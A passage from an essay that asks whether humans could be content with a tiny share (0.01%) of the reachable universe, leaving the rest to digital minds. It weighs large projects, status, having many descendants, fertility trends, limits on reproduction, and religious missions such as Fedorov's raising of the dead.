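They might also want each project to be bigger than the one before. Suppose the first uses as much energy as a quarter of one percent of the world's current annual consumption, in line with Apollo's share of output, and each later one uses 1% more than the last. Any finite stock of energy would eventually run out. If there are 10¹⁸ reachable stars and each shines like the Sun for ten billion years, humans could complete about 9,700 projects under policy A and about 8,800 under policy C. So if the number of projects is what matters,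 the small share is about 90% as good as having everything, which is the figure Shulman and Bostrom suggested. But the last 900 projects under policy A would use nearly all the resources, and someone who cares about the size of the final project would get only about 0.01% as much under policy C.

### When digital minds could do it better

Humans might also lose interest in great projects because digital minds could do them sooner and better. Whether they would depends on why they wanted the project. If they wanted to know what happens at the Planck energy, digital minds could build the accelerator and people could read the results. A human-built accelerator would be redundant, but people would still have their answer.

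If people value doing something themselves, it matters much less that others can do it better. People still climb Everest on foot, though a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. Several economists in Pecchi and Piga's volume think Keynes missed this side of human nature when he looked forward to an age of leisure. Richard Freeman observes that many people work for reasons other than money, and Edmund Phelps thinks people need problems that challenge the mind and engage the spirit. Pecchi and Piga add that Keynes's teacher Alfred Marshall thought new activities create new wants, rather than the other way round.

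If Marshall was right, people may never stop wanting new projects. But the economists are describing a wish for challenges, and how challenging something is depends on the people attempting it. Everest can challenge each new generation of climbers without getting any taller. A wish for fresh challenges could therefore last forever without requiring ever more resources.

Explorers are in a harder position, because part of the point of exploring is to be first. Digital minds could map every planet in the human share long before a human ship arrived. Humans could ask them to keep out to leave something to discover, but that would be a rule about how digital minds behave and wouldn't require more stars. Some people might still feel that exploring had become a game if digital minds could have told them the answer whenever they asked. Policy A wouldn't remove that feeling as long as digital minds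 existed, because they could be just as capable without owning anything.

### Wanting to be ahead

Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them puts us above others. Relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level of wealth. He expected absolute needs to be largely satisfied within a century, once living standards in the richer countries were four to eight times higher. He thought people might then work fifteen hours a week.

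Keynes was right about growth but mostly wrong about leisure. In the same volume, Fabrizio Zilibotti calculates that average income across the world, in a sample that leaves out the former Soviet bloc, rose about fourfold between 1950 and 2000 alone. Keynes's mistake about working hours is weak evidence that most human wants are competitive. People may have kept working to satisfy relative needs once they had met their absolute ones, but they may also have done so because they liked their jobs or because they hadn't shared in the growth.

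The economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea of relative needs in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argues that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone's desire for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. He called the things people compete for in this way "positional goods" but never clearly defined the term. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, if at all, without a loss of quality. These include status symbols, which lose their value when everyone has one. They also include beautiful landscapes, paintings by old masters and quiet places that crowds would spoil, all of which people can want without caring whether they are ahead of anyone.

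Earth is a positional good in this sense. Engineers could make many planets with similar beaches, but humans evolved on only one. People who care about that need the human share to include Earth, which would take up a tiny part of even a 0.01% share. A larger share wouldn't make room for more people on Earth's beaches.

*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a critical blog post, objects that Hirsch sees positional goods everywhere. There can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but the number of companies isn't fixed, and neither is the number of good jobs. Technology can also make some exclusive goods common. Tyssedal describes an older distinction by the economist Roy Harrod, who thought most people could never have a mansion because running one takes so many servants. Machines could do that work, unless the owner insists on human servants. These replies don't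 help someone who wants to be first, because there is only one first place.

The Harvard Crimson (1977), reviewing Hirsch, compared competition for status to a crowd at the circus. One man stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everyone is on tiptoe. Policy C would bring all humans back down together and leave their ranking unchanged. It would still disappoint someone who cares about the absolute size of their lead. A person who would have had 10,000 more stars than a rival under policy A would have only one more under policy C.

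A small share can't satisfy a wish for humanity to outdo digital minds, however rich the world becomes, because their wealth would grow as fast as humanity's. To have more than digital minds, humans as a group would need over half of everything. Even the 10% that Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest would leave digital minds with nine times as much. The wish to come out ahead therefore gives no reason to prefer 10% to 0.01%, unless narrowing the gap also matters.

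The average human could still be richer than the average digital mind. With eight billion humans, this would be true if there were more than about 80 trillion digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues think the reachable universe could support far more than that, around 10⁵⁸ digital human minds over its lifetime. So humans could be a tiny, wealthy minority while owning almost nothing as a group. Some digital minds might be far richer than any human, and most might be cleverer.

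### Owning only a moon

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that having much less than others is no great hardship in a rich enough world. He is addressing well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that anyone who isn't very rich when AI takes over the economy will fall into a permanent underclass. He replies that they will be fine even in the unlikely event that a few oligarchs end up with everything. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander concludes that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

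Alexander gave a more sober version in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, giving people with no savings 1% of all wealth could keep them as well off as they are today. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects the rich to give up at least that much.

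This argument is persuasive about comfort, provided that somebody hands over the moons. Alexander accepts that many people could suffer before the growth arrives, and that rule by a few oligarchs would threaten democracy and freedom even if everyone were rich. But a moon is a fixed amount, and owning one would not satisfy a person who wants humans to keep settling new galaxies. Policy C would give such a person far more, since dividing even the lowest estimate equally gives everyone 12,500 stars.

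Alexander also concedes that pride might matter. In a world where fortunes never changed hands, your neighbor could have "a 20% bigger moon" forever, and this might grate. He answers that wealth is only one kind of status, and that Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai have other kinds. If humans settle millions of galaxies, he thinks, historians will study the people alive today in extraordinary detail, and small acts could make someone famous for millions of years. Nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem, but people still name their daughters after St. Veronica, who according to legend lent Jesus a cloth to wipe his face.

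That sort of fame doesn't require any galaxies, but it is available only to people who live at the right time. Someone born on a human world a million years from now would have to find other ways to stand out. They could compare themselves only with other humans, as runners compare themselves with other runners and not with cars. This may be harder to keep up with digital minds, which, unlike cars, would be neighbors who could talk about how their achievements compare.

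## Having many descendants

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He complained that Bostrom asks how people much like Bostrom would want to live once machines could do everything for them. Hanson thought people from other cultures and centuries would find little about their own aims in the book. Bostrom hardly mentions honor, the pleasure of hearing conquered enemies lament, or having "descendants as numerous as the stars in the sky", which God promises Abraham in the Book of Genesis.

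Nobody can have descendants on another person's behalf, whereas someone who wants humans to settle other galaxies can stay at home and let other humans go. The aim of having many descendants is therefore agent-relative in an unusually strict sense. Digital minds and most other humans can't help with it, only a partner and the descendants themselves. The descendants have to want children of their own, and a larger share of the universe would give them room for children without making them want any.

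The biblical promise is finite, though. One of Hanson's readers replied that people can see only about 5,000 stars. If every descendant had five children with someone from outside the family, a couple would have more than 5,000 descendants by the sixth generation. Even someone who wanted as many descendants as there are reachable stars could be satisfied. With ten billion people around each star, humans living around 0.01% of the reachable stars would outnumber all of those stars by a million to one.

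### A large family, an endless line, or as many as possible

A wish for a large family can be fully satisfied. Raising twelve children is expensive today, but a person 10,000 times as rich could easily afford it, and people who want twelve children don't usually want thousands.

Whether a family line continues forever depends, at first, much more on the number of children than on the number of galaxies available. Suppose people in a large population have two children on average, and family sizes vary at random (following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts). About 20% of people will eventually have no living descendants, and nearly all of those lines will die out within four generations. For someone who has four children, the risk falls to about 0.2%.

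After that, the line mainly needs enough energy to live on. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support around 10³⁵ biological human lives. The small share could then support 10³¹, or about 10²¹ for each person alive today. A line that settled at 10,000 people, each living for a century, would use 100 of those lives a year and could last for about 10¹⁹ years if it could store energy for that long. The longest-lived stars will shine for perhaps a millionth of that time. No line can last forever on a finite stock of energy, even if humans keep everything.

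Wanting as many descendants as possible is the only clearly non-satiable version of this aim. If each descendant counts equally, the aim is linear, and policy C, which gives humans the small share, can fulfil it only 0.01% as well as policy A, in which humans keep everything. Probably few people have this aim. A man who did could donate sperm to every clinic that would take it, with little effort or expense, but fathering hundreds of children this way is so unusual that the few men who have done it make the news.

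Even for these people, the wish is less competitive than it looks, because families overlap. The number of places in a person's family tree doubles with each generation back and passes eight billion after 33 generations. In a population that keeps mixing, anyone whose line survives long enough becomes an ancestor of everyone, including their neighbors' descendants. Someone who wants many descendants therefore has reason to want a large humanity but little reason to crowd out other families. This argument doesn't apply to people who want to pass on as many of their genes as possible, because an ancestor's average contribution to each descendant shrinks as families mix. It also doesn't apply between colonies too far apart to intermarry.

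Whether digital minds can count as descendants matters much more. A person might accept copies of their own mind, or digital children modelled on themselves and a partner. If the reachable universe has room for 10⁵⁸ digital human minds, the small share has room for 10⁵⁴. That is 10¹⁹ times as many descendants as humans could have if they kept everything and stayed biological. Anyone who sincerely wants as many descendants as possible should therefore worry less about the size of the human share than about whether they could love digital descendants.

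### How quickly growth fills a share

A population that grows at a steady rate and has only 0.01% of a region runs out of room about 13.3 doublings before it would have filled the whole region. This is because the whole region is 10,000 times larger, and 2 to the power of 13.3 is about 10,000. The population runs out of room about 270 years earlier if it doubles every 20 years, and about 925 years earlier if it grows 1% a year.

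Suppose a community of one million people doubles every 20 years, and each star has room for ten billion people. On the lowest estimate of the small share, 10¹⁴ stars, the community would fill the share in about 1,200 years. With all 10¹⁸ stars, it could grow for about 1,460 years in total. Under either policy, growth would then have to stop, and any family that went on growing would leave less room for the others.

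So the small share is about 82% as good as everything if we judge by how long the community can keep growing, but still only 0.01% as good if we judge by its final population.

### The limit set by travel

In reality, no population could keep doubling for 1,200 years, because it couldn't reach new stars fast enough. Ships travelling at speed *v* for a time *t* can reach a ball of radius *vt*, with volume

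(4/3)π(*vt*)³.

Doubling the time therefore multiplies the space within reach by eight. A population that doubled every 20 years would grow a billionfold between its 600th and 1,200th years, while the space within its reach would grow only eightfold.

Space near the Sun contains roughly four stars per 1,000 cubic light years. If the community of one million spread at almost the speed of light, it would outgrow the stars within its reach after about 720 years, when it had settled about six million of them. That is less than a ten-millionth of the 10¹⁴ stars in the small share.

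From then on, the population could grow only as fast as the expanding frontier allowed. If the population is proportional to *t*³, its growth rate is 3/*t*, which is 0.3% a year after 1,000 years and 0.0003% a year after a million. The next doubling would then take another 260,000 years, and the empty space between galaxies would slow growth further.

If the human share is a ball centered on the Milky Way, policy C would allow as many descendants as policy A until ships reached the ball's edge, hundreds of millions of years from now. A narrow cone, which suits people who want an open frontier, would be much worse for this aim because it contains only a ten-thousandth of the stars at each distance. The same community would outgrow the cone after about 400 years.

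A distant block of stars would be even worse. If the human share began at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, people would need at least 2.5 million years to reach any of it. By then, a population that could double every 20 years would have had to put off 125,000 doublings. For people who want many descendants in the next few million years, the location of the human share matters far more than its size.

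### Communities that double in a generation

Some communities, such as the Amish, double about every 20 years. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, there were 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026. Their families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff compared a national survey with a large database of Amish records, and both gave a fertility rate of just over six children per woman.

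*How Do I Count Thee?* measures Amish growth in settlements, households, church districts and ordained men, and also finds doubling times mostly within a few years of 20. If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, there would be eight billion of them in about 285 years. But their growth may be slowing. Elizabethtown College's figures imply a doubling time of about 22 years since 2017, and the increase in the latest year alone implies 28.

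The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, of Israel are growing faster. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts their number at about 1.45 million and their growth at 4.2% a year, enough to double the population in about 17 years. Their fertility fell from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports lower figures from the Haredi Institute for Public Affairs, of 1.26 million people in late 2024 and 6.1 children per woman. Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) projects that Haredi women will average 4.3 children by the end of the 2030s.

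Birth rates have also fallen sharply among the Hutterites, who live on communal farms in Canada and the United States. In the first half of the 20th century, Hutterite women had more than ten children on average. By 1990 they had 4.8, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. A 2024 directory lists 58,392 Hutterites, and estimates for 2009 range from about 47,000 to 55,000. At that rate of growth, their population would take between about 50 and 190 years to double. Steven Nolt, who directs the center that did the count, suggests that architecture may be partly responsible for the smaller families, because colonies build homes to a fairly standard plan, whereas an Amish family can add a room.

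These communities show that people can double their numbers in a generation without great wealth, but they aren't evidence that anyone wants as many descendants as possible. Couples may have eight children for religious reasons, or because all their neighbors do, without thinking much about how many descendants they will have in a thousand years.

### Will inherited fertility reverse population decline?

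Most of the world, however, is moving toward smaller families. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. It projects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier and lower peak of about nine billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde attributes falling fertility to modern life, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive.

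Some researchers expect the decline to reverse because people from large families tend to have large families. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this tendency into the United Nations' population model. They used the fact that the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has, since large families supply more of the children and childless women supply none. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the gap is one child whatever the average is, so when women have two children on average, the average child comes from a family with three children.

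Collins and Page estimated how much of this gap passes to the next generation by multiplying it by the heritability of fertility, the share of the differences in family size that genes account for. In studies of modern populations, this is mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. They used 0.3, which raises average fertility by 0.3 children per generation if nothing else changes. In their model, world fertility at the end of this century is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

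Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that inheritance alone can't guarantee growth. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of the daughters grow up to want large families too. Each woman in the group is then replaced by only 0.96 women like her, so the group shrinks despite having more than enough children. In general, if no one joins from outside, a high-fertility group shrinks whenever

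*p* × *F* < 1,

where *F* is the number of daughters per woman and *p* is the proportion who keep their mothers' preference. The example of Arenberg and colleagues also lets a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women switch to wanting large families, and the population still shrinks by about 1% per generation.

The Amish are far from meeting this condition. Six children means about three daughters, and if 85% of them stay Amish and keep the same preference, *p* × *F* is about 2.55. Even if Haredi fertility falls to 4.3, the community will keep growing as long as about half the daughters have equally large families. People leaving is therefore unlikely to stop either community from growing.

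Falling fertility within the group is a more serious threat. Arenberg and colleagues found that women were having fewer children by age 30 in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries. The number also fell in each of 16 groups of women in India, including those with the highest fertility. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) found that Amish fertility around Geauga, Ohio, closely followed the national trend downwards, though from a much higher level.

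Culture can also change fertility much faster than genes do in Collins and Page's model. At the model's rate of 0.3 children per generation, regaining the roughly five children per woman that the Hutterites lost within a few decades would take more than 17 generations. One of the paper's two authors, replying to another of Hanson's posts on Overcoming Bias, agreed that it was fair to ask whether fertility would climb back above replacement. Over thousands of years, though, a single community that stayed well above replacement would be enough to restart world population growth, so humans could still eventually fill their share even if their population peaked this century.

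### Limits on having children

Rich countries mostly let people have as many children as they like and support those whose parents can't. Digital minds could bankrupt such a system as easily as they could exhaust a basic income, so Bostrom and colleagues would restrict who creates new minds. Without restrictions, they think, we risk an economy in which vast numbers of minds get only what they need to keep working.

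A society could require parents to set aside an endowment large enough to give each new mind a good life. People could then have as many children as they could afford. Suppose the world were 100 million times as rich per human as it is today, and each endowment were ten times today's average wealth. An average person could then afford 1,000 children under policy C and ten million under policy A. The rule would protect the children, but someone who wanted as many as possible would still be short of resources.

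Bostrom and colleagues would also allow occasional children without an endowment, provided the population grew no faster than the economy. This allowance could become very small. If the economy could grow only by settling new stars, a population of one billion could add about 3,000 people a year after a million years of expansion.

Birth quotas would give rich and poor the same number of children. They would also make a larger human share useless to someone who wanted more children, unless the authorities raised the quota.

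If digital minds can vote and copy themselves, Bostrom and colleagues say, a society must deny some people an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let power go to whoever pays for the most copies. One way to give up equal votes is for parents to split their votes with their children, so that a family's total never changes and nobody can win elections by multiplying. But if a couple's two votes eventually passed to six children, each would have a third of a vote, while another couple's only child would have two. That seems unfair to the six, who didn't choose to have so many siblings.

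### Can humans be exempt?

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing limits on digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same limits on humans with the same abilities. They imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. At one every five minutes, a household could produce about 105,000 children a year. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would quickly introduce quotas, or make prospective parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their votes with their duplicates.

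The example is convincing, but it supports rules based on how fast someone reproduces, not on what they are made of. For example, a rule requiring every parent to provide an endowment for each child could apply to both humans and digital minds. In a very rich world, it would hardly affect a couple who wanted three children, but it would stop a digital mind from making a million copies that it couldn't support.

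A permanent limit that applies only to digital minds is harder to defend. A digital population that doubled every day would grow ten-thousandfold in less than two weeks, while the Amish would take about 270 years at their usual rate. This difference is a good reason to regulate digital reproduction first. But 270 years is very short compared with the life of a star, and human communities that kept growing would eventually cause the same problems. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that evolution may favor people who use modern prosperity to have larger families.

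Matching limits on reproduction would matter less if humans and digital minds had separate shares. If humans overcrowded their 0.01%, they would make themselves poorer but leave digital minds no worse off, as long as humans stayed within their borders. The same would be true of digital minds and their 99.99%. Each side could set its own limits, although both would have an interest in preventing the creation of miserable lives. But if they shared a welfare system or an electorate, they would need common rules.

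The difficulty of enforcement is also a reason to restrict human parents less than digital minds, even if humans don't matter more. Governments that limit human births have to interfere with people's bodies or punish families for children they already have, and some have done so brutally. They could limit the copying of digital minds by controlling access to computer hardware, without interfering with anyone's body. But a digital mind might want a child as badly as any human does, and gentler enforcement wouldn't make the refusal hurt less.

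Any limits on having descendants should apply to parents before a child exists. Shulman and Bostrom hold that neither what a mind is made of nor how it came into existence makes a difference in itself to its moral status. The thousandth copy of a digital mind therefore has as strong a claim to a decent life as the original, even if making the copy was illegal.

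## Religious missions

Amish and Haredi families are large partly for religious reasons, but some religions also set tasks far bigger than raising children, such as preaching to everyone, saving every being that suffers, or bringing back the dead. A believer may doubt that humans are free to give up 99.99% of the universe while such a task is unfinished.

Whether a small share would frustrate a mission depends on whether the mission has an end point, whether it needs matter and energy or access to minds, whether humans must carry it out, and whether the tradition expects human resources to complete it at all. The table gives short answers for four missions.

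| Mission | Point of completion? | Main need | Must humans do it? | Do human resources complete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian preaching to all nations | Yes | Access to minds | Not only humans | No, God does |
| Bodhisattva vow to save all beings | Perhaps never | Access to minds | No | No |
| Fedorov's raising of the dead | Yes | Matter, energy and knowledge | Yes | Yes, with God working through people |
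| Latter-day Saint eternal increase | No | God's power | Yes, couples in the highest heaven | No |

### Preaching to all nations

At the end of the Gospel of Matthew, the risen Jesus tells his disciples to teach all nations and baptize them, a command that Christians call the Great Commission. Earlier in the same Gospel, he says that the end will come after the message has reached every nation. If the two passages are read together, the commission can be completed without everyone converting. The Greek word for "nations" means peoples rather than states, and some missionary organizations keep lists of peoples with few or no Christians, hoping to reach them all.

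Many Christians understand the command more broadly, as a duty to each new generation. That duty lasts as long as people have children, but a small share doesn't make it harder to fulfil, because a smaller human population has proportionally fewer teachers and fewer people to teach. Nobody misses the gospel because humans never settled some planet, since the people who would have lived there don't exist. A Christian who wants as many believers as possible does lose something under policy C, which gives humans 0.01%, but that is a wish for a larger population.

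The commission requires little property. When Jesus first sent the twelve disciples out to preach, he told them to take no gold, silver or spare coat. The commission also doesn't depend on humans alone. In the Book of Revelation an angel preaches to every nation, and in Luke Jesus says that if his disciples fell silent, the stones would cry out.

Digital minds could make the task much larger. In the Gospel of Mark, the disciples must preach to "every creature". William of Vorilong, a 15th-century Franciscan, considered a similar problem about people on other worlds. He thought they would not be sinners, because they didn't descend from Adam, but that Christ's death on Earth could redeem the inhabitants of even infinitely many worlds. Digital minds don't biologically descend from Adam either, and Shulman and Bostrom imagine that some could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect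 motivation, and never do anything wrong. Christians may well disagree about whether such a mind needs the gospel, but if it does, the task extends to the whole digital population.

### Saving numberless beings

In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who seeks awakening for the sake of all beings. Zen communities regularly chant a vow that begins, in a common English version, "Beings are numberless; I vow to save them." Saving them means leading them out of the cycle of death and rebirth.

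If "numberless" means infinitely many, no finite amount of resources brings the vow closer to completion. If humans could teach a billion beings with the small share and ten trillion by keeping everything (policy A), both numbers would still be zero as a fraction of infinity. If the word only means "too many to count", it may be possible to complete the vow, but Buddhists expect to work towards it over countless lifetimes. The 8th-century monk Shantideva prayed to remain for as long as space endures, to dispel the misery of the world.

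A bodhisattva has no reason to want more beings to exist, because each would be one more to save. But the vow to save all beings would cover any digital minds that did exist and could suffer. In the Diamond Sutra, a Mahayana scripture, the Buddha includes among those to be saved beings born from eggs and from wombs, beings with and without physical form, and beings with and without perception. Even digital minds designed for constant pleasure might need help, as do the gods of Buddhist cosmology, who live in bliss for ages but still die and are reborn. Humans needn't do the saving, since bodhisattvas can be reborn as gods or animals.

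These beings need teaching most. In the same sutra, the Buddha says that explaining four lines of the teaching to somebody else earns more merit than giving away whole world systems full of treasure. He also warns against keeping count. However many beings a bodhisattva leads to liberation, he says, in truth no being has reached it, and a bodhisattva who still thinks in terms of separate beings isn't a real one. Interpreters disagree about what this means, but it is hard to reconcile with a linear aim.

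### Raising the dead

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, thought all living people should unite to bring back everyone who had ever died. He called this the "common task" and expected science to accomplish it. Dobieszewski (2012), in *Nikolai Fyodorov*, explains that Fedorov distinguished the Russian word *voskresenie*, resurrection that God brings about for people, from the similar *voskreshenie*, the raising of the dead that God accomplishes through people. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, describe the common task as a collective duty that the living owe to the dead. Fedorov hated the idea of progress because it let each generation profit from the deaths of earlier ones.

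Tsiolkovsky, the rocket theorist who called Earth a cradle, was sixteen when he met Fedorov, according to The Space Review's *Resurrecting Nikolai Fedorov*. Fedorov wanted expeditions to search space for particles that had once belonged to people's ancestors. He also thought the resurrected would need other planets to live on, because Earth couldn't hold everyone at once. In a passage that appears in Vox Nova's *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, he argues that giving up celestial space means giving up on a moral human existence and on solving Malthus's problem of population outgrowing its means of support.

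The task is enormous but finite. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, roughly twelve times today's population. If they shared 0.01% of the Sun's output, each would have about 160 million times the power that an average person uses now. On the lowest estimate of the small share, 10¹⁴ stars, each would have 1,000 stars. Chepurin and Dubilet think Fedorov's project implies a restoration for all beings. Including the mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ of them, would require room for about 6,600 more individuals per star.

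Matter for new bodies wouldn't be scarce either. At 50 kilograms each, 100 billion bodies would weigh about a trillionth as much as Earth. It would be far harder to discover which particles had belonged to whom and what those people had been like, but owning more galaxies wouldn't obviously help. If some of the particles had drifted into digital minds' territory, humans would need permission to search there, but they wouldn't need to own it.

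The number of people to house would also stop growing, because Fedorov wanted people to put the energy they now spend on having children into raising the dead. Dobieszewski describes this as turning from an endless future towards a definite past. Fedorov also expected the resurrected to be immortal, which is impossible with a finite stock of energy. But if the small share can support 10³¹ biological human lives, each of the 100 billion resurrected people could live for 10²⁰ ordinary lifetimes.

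Two of Fedorov's wishes are harder to satisfy with a small share. He wanted the resurrected generations to govern all the worlds and make them a single work of art. That aim can be completed, but only if humans have all the worlds. He also deplored the "hateful division of the world", and excerpts in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection* show that he thought everyone had a duty to take part in the task. He would presumably have disliked any agreement that split the universe between two groups with separate purposes. Raising the human share to 10% wouldn't answer this complaint, but it might help if digital minds joined the task. Fedorov based the duty on descent from the dead, so it would matter whether digital minds counted as humanity's children.

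### Eternal increase

*Resurrecting Nikolai Fyodorovich Fyodorov* (Cannon, 2007) compares Fedorov with Joseph Smith (1805–1844), founder of the Latter-day Saint movement. Both men felt a strong duty to their ancestors and took a fairly practical approach to fulfilling prophecy. Latter-day Saints undergo baptism and other rites on behalf of the dead, who they believe can then choose whether to accept the rites.

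This task is finite and doesn't require the resources of other stars. If the rites for one dead person take three hours, a million members each giving 100 hours a year could finish the work for 100 billion people in 3,000 years. The main obstacle is that most of the dead left no record of their names. Latter-day Saints expect divine help with this during Christ's thousand-year reign on Earth.

Joseph Smith taught that couples who marry for eternity and keep their covenants can reach the highest heaven and go on having children there. This aim, called eternal increase, can never be completed. A revelation he recorded in 1843 promises "a continuation of the seeds forever and ever". The promise is to the couple themselves, so digital minds could not fulfil it for them.

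Giving humanity a small share would not frustrate the Latter-day Saint promise of endless offspring to particular couples. Those couples have risen from the dead and share in God's power, so their increase doesn't depend on how humans and digital minds divide the galaxies. The increase may well require matter, since Joseph Smith taught that spirit is a refined kind of matter. But in the Book of Moses, a Latter-day Saint scripture, God speaks of having created worlds without number and of works that have no end, so no agreement among God's creatures could exhaust the supply.

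A believer who expects God to keep this promise through human technology might disagree, because eternal increase could then require actual galaxies. But even a 100% share is finite, so it couldn't provide eternal increase.

### Access to minds

Preachers would gain far more listeners from access to digital minds than from a larger human share. If the reachable universe could support 10³⁵ biological human lives or 10⁵⁸ digital minds, keeping all of it for humans instead of 0.01% would give missionaries 10,000 times as many humans to teach. Access to the digital minds would give them about 10²⁷ times as many listeners as the small human share would. A missionary who believed that digital minds could be saved might therefore prefer policy C, provided the digital minds were free to listen.

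Human preachers could never teach 10⁵⁸ listeners one at a time, but converts can teach others, and a single believer would become 10⁵⁸ after about 193 doublings. The speed of light and the listeners' willingness would limit this much more than human wealth would.

Exclusion is a more serious threat. Owners might keep digital minds on closed networks, or delete them after a few minutes of work. Speed could also be a barrier. A one-hour sermon would last nearly six weeks for a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, so human missionaries would probably need digital colleagues. Designers could even use the kind of preference engineering that Shulman and Bostrom discuss to create minds incapable of religious interest, and owning more galaxies would not help missionaries convert them.

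The same methods could produce minds that believed from the start. A religious group could then create believers in proportion to its hardware, which would make its mission a linear aim. Shulman and Bostrom note that people already pass on their values to children through education and dialogue, but that fixing a child's dispositions by genetic engineering would be more controversial. Missionary religions have a further reason to hesitate, since the Great Commission is a command to teach, and creating a mind that already believes probably doesn't count as teaching it. Christians who think faith must be freely chosen would not accept such minds as converts.

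Missionaries' access to digital minds also has to leave those minds free to refuse. Many might not want to hear from missionaries, just as many humans don't, and a duty to preach doesn't oblige anyone to listen. Open borders would also let digital minds preach to humans.

### Shrines without limit

Among religious aims, the wish to honor God or the Buddha with ever more shrines comes closest to being linear. In 8th-century Japan, Empress Shōtoku had craftsmen make a million miniature wooden pagodas, each to hold a printed Buddhist charm. Someone with 0.01% of her materials could have made only 100, and would have achieved only 0.01% as much if every pagoda counts equally. Better technology allows more acts of devotion with the same materials, but it doesn't change this ratio. Some modern prayer wheels contain microfilm with millions of copies of a mantra, but 10,000 times as much microfilm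 still holds 10,000 times as many copies.

Policy C frustrates a religious mission to build shrines only if more shrines are always better and those built by digital minds don't count. A believer who wants God to be praised, no matter by whom, could be delighted if digital minds filled their galaxies with temples. If humans must build the shrines, the believer's aim is agent-relative, and humanity's small share would leave 99.99% of it unfulfilled.

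The Bible gives some grounds for doubting that God wants ever more buildings. When King Solomon dedicated the temple in Jerusalem, he said that heaven could not contain God, much less the house he had built. A psalm calls on the sun, moon and stars to praise God, apparently just as they are. Still, people have made great sacrifices for religious buildings, so it is easy to believe the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god.

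### Duties that cannot be partly fulfilled

A believer can reply that this arithmetic wrongly treats a command from God as a preference with diminishing returns, when obeying part of a command doesn't make the rest less binding. In one of Jesus's parables, a shepherd with a hundred sheep leaves ninety-nine of them to look for one that is lost. The Letter of James warns that whoever keeps the whole law but fails on one point is guilty of breaking all of it. Fedorov also rejected partial success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov* quotes his preference for "complete and universal salvation" over an outcome in which the righteous forever watch sinners suffer.

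This is a powerful objection to calling the small share 90% as good as everything, because a duty that is either fulfilled or not can't be 90% fulfilled. But it doesn't automatically support a larger share, since extra resources matter only if they make the difference between fulfilling the duty and failing. The small share has ample room for all of Fedorov's resurrected ancestors, so more galaxies wouldn't help fulfill the duty to resurrect them. A duty to save infinitely many beings would remain unfulfilled even if humans kept everything. All-or-nothing duties count against policy C only if they require more than 0.01% of resources but no more than 100%, as Fedorov's wish to govern every world does.

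A believer can avoid this problem by saying that the duty is to give God everything one can, whether or not the work is ever complete. Deuteronomy commands people to love God with all their heart, soul and might. On this view, anyone who agrees to policy C gives up galaxies that they might have devoted to God, and using the rest well does not excuse this.

Christians have a partial answer in the parable of the talents, in which a master entrusts money to his servants. One turns five talents into ten, another turns two into four, and the master praises both in the same words. He condemns only the servant who buried his money. This should reassure a believer who ends up with a small share. It is less helpful to a believer deciding whether to accept one, because the servants had no say in how much they received. But nobody has yet reached these galaxies, so it is unclear that they are the believer's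 to give up. A believer who thinks that everything belongs to God might also accept that God could entrust most of it to other minds.

Latter-day Saint scripture excuses believers from work that others prevent them from finishing. Mobs had driven Joseph Smith's followers out of Missouri before they could build a temple there. In a revelation that Smith recorded afterward, in 1841, God accepts the offerings of people who tried with all their might and no longer requires the work of them. This would excuse believers whom a more powerful civilization had shut out, but not those who had never tried.

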